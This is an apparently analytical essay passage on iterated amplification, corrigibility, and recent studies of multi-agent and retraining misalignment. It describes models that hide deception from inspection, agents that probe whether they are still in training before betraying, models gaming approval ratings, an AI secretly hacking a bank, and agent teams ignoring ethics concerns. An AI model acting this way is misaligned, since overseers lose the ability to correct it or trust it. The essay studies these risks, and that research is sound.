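Since short shifts and small pieces cause so much of the trouble, it is worth asking why Christiano wanted them. An AI system that almost always behaves well may still fail on rare inputs, just as an unusually manipulative message might lead a sensible person to do something terrible. *Security amplification* is the problem of using such a system to build one for which bad inputs are rarer. (Reducing the chance of random failures is a separate problem, reliability amplification.)

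In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes using meta-execution, the shared-memory scheme, to keep what each member reads simpler than the whole question. He defines complexity by imagining that some strategy that is not actively evil picks a question at random. Roughly, a question is simple if this process is likely to produce it, and elaborate manipulation would almost never come up. He then needs to argue that all questions below some level of complexity are safe, and that the group behaves corrigibly as long as every individual does. He calls an agent corrigible if it is inclined to help the overseer and to keep the overseer informed and in control.

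That last step raises the composition problem again, this time for corrigibility rather than alignment in general. Showing each member only a small piece of the input makes that member harder to manipulate, but it doesn't automatically protect the group. The input could contain a harmful program that the members carry out together, even though each reads only a few harmless symbols.

The small pieces also have a drawback. Much of what a translator knows is stored in neural connections that respond only to whole sentences in context, so that knowledge can't be used if nobody sees a whole sentence. Christiano accepts this, and describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to "the billion most common queries".

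Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the loss goes well beyond skills such as translation. Dai's own attempts to be corrigible seem to involve building a picture of the user, using it to interpret the request, and balancing the request against the user's morals and the need to keep the user in control. Most of this is tacit. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a sentence was ambiguous.

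The system could try to learn these things from outside, such as by reading or asking other people. Dai sees two difficulties. First, ordinary machine learning could do the same, so it is unclear what amplification adds. Second, the choice between large and small pieces comes back, because long exchanges might corrupt the people who answer and short ones would not convey enough.

In Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and it hacks into the user's bank undetected because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano classes this as a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible if it had hidden the hack to keep the user from correcting it. He expects a competent system to avoid such a simple mistake, and he doesn't think the mistake would be severe enough to prevent later correction. He hopes to find a starting core that adds no incorrigible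 optimization as it is amplified and that gets better at modeling users and detecting ambiguity, though he doesn't expect it to be good at those tasks at first.

Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood the term and added a note to the essay. Christiano thought his own public writing had made the misreading easy, and called the essay "a reasonable but not decisive objection". I think that is about right, although his reply succeeds partly because it uses the term in a weaker sense. A system can be corrigible in Christiano's sense and still rob a bank by mistake, and Dai doubted that most people would call such a system aligned.

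William, a commenter on the essay, suspected a trade-off between safety and competence. Overseers who see a lot may be competent but open to manipulation, while overseers restricted to a small set of questions may be safe but not competent enough. William was uncertain whether any level of restriction in between would make overseers both safe and competent enough.

### Teams of language models

Developers now routinely run teams of language models, so researchers can test the general claim about groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists corrigibility as a property that a group may lack even if its members have it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, an Anthropic-led study from April. They gave 12 tasks to single models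 and to teams of copies of the same model.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy team of managers, specialists and interns, who communicate by email, writes a business plan for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one task, a bank wants more profit from its loans and mentions that its most profitable borrowers include lower-income households and some minority communities. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these groups and proposed a program to improve customers' finances. It scored 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 for ethics. A team of copies proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, pushing them to refinance, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators. It scored 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

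A panel of language models gave each plan an ethics score from 1 to 7 for how well it followed principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Over the ten consulting tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points lower than single copies. Single copies refuse more often, and refusals get very high scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. Human raters, who didn't know which system had written which plan, also found the teams' plans less ethical. Only one person rated each plan, so it is unclear how much raters would agree.

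The other two tasks are software projects, and one of them shows how a team can lose track of a constraint. The program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, and less than 5 percent of them could be misinformation. In one run, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that moved misinformation to the top. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single copy that wrote both parts itself.

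Shen and colleagues attribute the gap largely to decomposition, based on reading transcripts. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as web search or financial projections, contributed to the plan without considering them. Coordination made things worse because some agents ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders out of later messages. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the decomposition while holding everything else fixed. Changing the team's structure, for example from a hierarchy to a flat group, made little difference.

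Review didn't solve the problem. Agents in the software team needed a colleague's approval for their work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it without looking for conflicts with their own work. Shen and colleagues also mention that simple review-based fixes failed to close the gap, but they give no figures. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes checking will be the easy part, although these reviews were far more superficial than the checks Christiano has in mind.

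The results depend heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than those of single copies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sepsis task is to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat. Treatment is expensive, and each missed case lowers the ethics score.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting (ten tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
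| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment but didn't change in news. Sonnet 4's gaps were similar to Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails. Measured against OpenAI's published rules, the GPT models showed a gap in only some tasks. The loss from working in groups therefore depends on the model and the task, which fits Christiano's view that misalignment has particular causes. But nobody could have predicted from a single copy's behavior which tasks would keep the gap.

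These teams differ importantly from Christiano's scheme because their agents play roles in a business, work toward a client's goal and choose whom to listen to. In amplification, the overseer keeps the original question and the helpers have no client. The ethics score also measures obedience to a developer's principles rather than whether the agents are trying to do what an overseer wants, and the bank's executives might have been happy with the team's plan.

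The study also does not test Yudkowsky's case, since a single copy of Opus 4.1 could understand each task. It is closer to Dai's worry about fragments. Concern for the borrowers disappeared because nobody had written it into the narrower jobs, and an overseer could lose it in the same way by asking a helper only for "financial projections".

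## Whether training a fast copy keeps the alignment

Even a strong, fully aligned amplified system would be too slow to use. If one round of amplification turns a one-second policy into one that takes a day, a second round that calls the day-long policy 86,400 times would take about 237 years. Distilling the slow system into a fast model before each new round avoids this.

But the fast model is a new system, and good results in training show only that it matches the slow one on the examples people tried. It might match for the wrong reasons, or behave differently on other inputs. Every round of training therefore has to preserve alignment. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the scheme.

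### Exact and inexact copies

Yudkowsky found exact imitation of people the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has that person's values, while a system trained to win the person's approval may learn only how to get it.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. Beating the Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could pass for a particular person all day would need that person's abilities on top of its own, so it would probably be smarter than any human. Amplification could not make this first imitator safe, because amplification can't start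 without it. The builders would already have the dangerous, unaligned superintelligence they were trying to avoid.

A weaker model could imitate people inexactly, but this brings back what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers train an AI system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test the program on scrambled cubes and count its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. The tests would not detect this, so training on the test scores would not discourage it. The developers want a program optimized only for solving cubes, and no simple score measures that. Competitors who don't care about hidden behavior can just train on the score.

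How far an inexact copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would mostly trust a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points less intelligent, if he could be sure that this was the only difference. If he knew only that human judges could not tell the copy from the original, he would have no protection against differences that the judges can't detect. Repeating the process adds to the problem, because each later model is an inexact copy of a group of inexact copies.

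### Overseeing the fast model

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought exact imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. He hoped instead to train imitators that make many mistakes but do no problematic optimization, so that a less intelligent copy would still be aligned. This required solving two further problems.

One approach is *informed oversight*, giving the overseer enough insight into a model to recognize when an action serves a hidden purpose. Amplification should help, because an overseer with many copies of the current model ought to be smarter than the model in training. But being smarter is not enough if the model has learned something the overseer doesn't know. Christiano suggested training a second model that shares weights with the first and explains its actions. For the Rubik's Cube program, the explanation would have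 to include why the program uses memory so strangely. Nobody can easily check whether such an explanation is complete, so this is another case of the inaccessible-information problem.

The other problem is performance in the worst case, since an overseer can correct only the behavior that comes up in training. In 2018 Christiano listed three possible approaches:

- **Adversarial training:** another system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on them. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, a hundred times more searching finds only six or seven more.
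- **Verification:** developers prove that no input leads to bad behavior. They then need a formal definition of bad behavior, or some substitute for one.
- **Transparency:** people examine the model's internal calculations. If they keep removing the failures they understand, they may be left with the ones they don't.

Christiano was more hopeful about failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm than about ordinary mistakes. Training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A part that could plan a betrayal must therefore have run on the training examples, where people have a chance to notice it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) is an early example of searching for failures. It tested a filter for descriptions of injuries, which are much easier to recognize than hidden purposes. People used a software tool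 to find texts that got past the filter, and the researchers trained the filter on those texts.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that if informed oversight or reliability proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He had earlier considered using large ensembles. In the version Yudkowsky describes, developers train a million different predictors, hoping that at least one is honest. When the predictors disagree, the developers check what a real person does and discard those that were wrong. This could require a million times as much computation. Christiano had hoped to represent the ensemble more efficiently, but by 2018 he was pessimistic about that and preferred verification and transparency.

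The extra computation matters because other developers can skip the safety measures. Yudkowsky was willing to consider a slowdown of about 20 to 1, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* estimated how much longer OpenAI would take to build a general AI system if it used IDA with safe distillation, giving a 5 percent chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30 percent for at most ten times and 60 percent for at most a hundred times. These are one person's guesses, and they concern development time, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing computation. Still, they show why a safe method of distillation might not be enough. In 2017 Christiano put the chance of the basic strategy eventually working for state-of-the-art systems at "perhaps as high as 50%".

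### Imitation or approval

The resources needed and the risks also depend on how the fast model learns from the slow system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two methods. In imitative amplification, the model learns to copy the amplified system's answers. With unlimited data, model size and training time, repeated rounds lead to HCH, in which people do all the thinking. In approval-based amplification, the amplified system rates the model's answers, and training maximizes the ratings.

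The approval version has a different limit, in which a person consults a model that maximizes the approval of another person, who consults an older model, and so on. Any of those models might have learned to game its ratings, so Hubinger thinks it would be difficult to guarantee that the whole system is aligned. An advantage of approval is that people can often recognize good ideas they couldn't have had themselves. But they can also approve of a convincing bad idea, and may not notice the mistake for a long time.

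Training on approval is less sensitive to random errors than imitation is. Christiano pointed out that an overseer who fails 1 percent of the time changes the average reward by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model still has a strong incentive to avoid terrible actions. A model trained to imitate the overseer would learn to copy the failures. Hubinger mentions a compromise that leads back to HCH, in which the person rates an answer by how close it is to the answer they would have given before seeing it. This gives up much of the benefit of judging, since the person's own answer becomes the standard again.

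The overseer also has to decide when to inspect the model. If it inspects only between periods of training, the model may already have become deceptive and be able to hide it. Training continuously against the overseer's estimate of danger could prevent deception from developing, but it could also produce a model that passes inspection without being safe. The overseer may also not remain more capable than the model. Hubinger notes that a model could become stronger than the system it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same work.

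### How errors build up

Random errors can accumulate even if no model is deceptive. As an illustration, suppose that each answer depends on two subanswers, that one bad subanswer always ruins the result, and that each round of training adds one percentage point of error. If eₙ is the largest possible error rate after round n, in percent, then:

eₙ₊₁ = 2eₙ + 1

The bound on the error rate starts at 1 percent and rises to 3, 7, 15 and 31 percent. By the seventh round it exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer rules anything out. The real error rate could be much lower, because an overseer may notice a bad subanswer and ask again.

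*Reliability amplification* is Christiano's proposal for reversing this growth. Three copies of the model discuss a question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being bad, the chance that at least two are bad is only about 0.03 percent. The chance that exactly one is bad is almost 3 percent, and picking a proposal at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, so the error would still be about 1 percent. The method therefore helps only if good copies can recognize good proposals better than chance.

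If they always could, and every subanswer in the illustration came from such a vote, the bound would settle at about 1.07 percent instead of climbing to 31. But there are several ways this could fail:

- Good copies may disagree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which are good, voting doesn't help.
- Over a series of actions, each copy may have its own plan. Once the group adopts one copy's first step, the others may not know how to continue it.
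- A bad copy that is much smarter than the others may win the argument.
- Discussion leaves less time for the question itself.

Christiano expressed the last trade-off as a condition. Let reliability amplification cut the error rate by a factor R at a cost of Δ in capability, and let capability amplification add Δ′ in capability while raising the error rate by a factor R′. Combining the two steps gives a net gain if:

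Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

When a step up in capability reduces reliability, restoring that reliability must use up less capability than the step added. Christiano thought this quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

The assumption of independent errors looks especially doubtful for copies of one trained model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. If three copies always fail together, voting leaves the error rate at 1 percent. If each copy has a 60 percent chance of failing on some difficult question, a majority fails about 65 percent of the time, so voting raises the error rate. The paper also predicts that training will concentrate errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, which would weaken oversight too.

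### A broad basin of corrigibility

Voting tries to remove errors, but Christiano also hoped that small ones would correct themselves. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he considers an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly. Most agents with slightly wrong goals would build successors with the same wrong goals. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseer's goals, and even without knowing those goals exactly, it could tell that the overseer would like its understanding to improve. Many imperfect starting points would therefore lead toward alignment, which Christiano calls a broad "basin of attraction". He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. An amplified group whose values drifted would try to correct the drift, as long as it was still corrigible.

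A commenter in another discussion suspected that the broad basin contains agents that only seem corrigible until they have a chance to take over. Such an agent might spend 99 percent of its thinking on helping the overseer and 1 percent on working out whether it is still in training, and its behavior in training would look perfect. Christiano replied that this agent was never in the basin. He uses "broad basin" to mean that an agent can't leave it through a series of tiny changes, so a betrayal has to be a distinct event, which worst-case methods might catch. For example, an adversary that shares the agent's weights might use that same 1 percent of its thinking to find the situations that would trigger a betrayal. The basin therefore doesn't remove the need for worst-case methods, and *Corrigibility* itself says that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures of robustness.

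Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility would last as a system became more intelligent. He compares training for corrigibility to training a mind to believe that 51 is prime. Such a mind is possible, but nearly everything else it learned about arithmetic would give it reason to drop the belief. He thinks deferring to people similarly conflicts with most ways of thinking well. Christiano expects training for corrigibility to be more like breeding an animal for docility, and he thinks there is a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

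### Two retraining studies from 2026

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied how a language model's behavior can change over many rounds of training on its own output. They started with 20 harmful requests that their models refused or answered safely. They added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each request and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to each successive word of its answer. They then trained the model to assign the same probabilities without the remark. Each update started from the latest version of the model.

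On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, the rate of compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 14B. These figures are close to worst-case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the stage of training with the most harmful behavior, excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. The models in these tests also wrote their training answers with the remark present. When they wrote them without it, compliance reached 47 to 57 percent. Praise for refusing caused the problem, with compliance rising to as much as 64 percent when a simulated user gave general positive feedback, but the remark "Do not help with my request" did not.

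Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect, but training on specially selected ones raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to 83 percent. The selection method used one of the already misaligned models to find prompts that would push the trained model toward its behavior, so this result doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer and that these changes add up over repeated training. The effect was stronger in larger models.

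In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less growth. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or misalignment, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. When each generation started from the initial model and learned by copying text, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth usually came with less coherent writing, and in one case the model ended up repeating emojis. Small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decay.

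The exception was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits often grew until they reached an extreme when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but this mostly stopped when each round started from the initial weights.

| Experiment | Starting weights in each round | What training rewards | Usual result |
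|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, self-distillation | Latest model | Matching the model's own predictions with a remark added | Large rise in harmful compliance with some remarks |
| Roe and colleagues, copying text | Initial model | Reproducing the previous model's text | Traits hold or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | Previous model | Preferring the previous model's answers to the initial model's | Traits often grow |
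| Roe and colleagues, DPO with a reset | Initial model | The same preference | Little or no growth |

The two DPO experiments are the best evidence that carrying weights over matters, because the other conditions were similar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try resetting the weights, so their results may have more to do with the remarks or the training method than with carried-over weights. A plausible common cause is that the remark and the DPO preference each keep pushing the model in one direction, and the carried-over weights preserve each push. AlphaGo Zero also carries its weights over, and an IDA system could do the same. Resetting them would be an easy precaution to test, though a full reset would make distillation require more training, and errors could still pass from round to round through the training answers.

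The fading of traits is also only partly reassuring. As traits faded in these experiments, behavior usually moved back toward that of the initial model, which is good if the trait is misalignment. But if alignment is itself a trait that the overseer added to the initial model, it might fade in the same way.

Neither study amplifies a model by decomposing tasks. The models that produce the training data have no helpers and no overseer who combines subanswers, so they are not much smarter than the models they train. Christiano's case for informed oversight depends on the overseer being much smarter than the model it trains. The studies don't test his basin of corrigibility either, because the models only answer prompts and have no opportunity to inspect or correct their successors.
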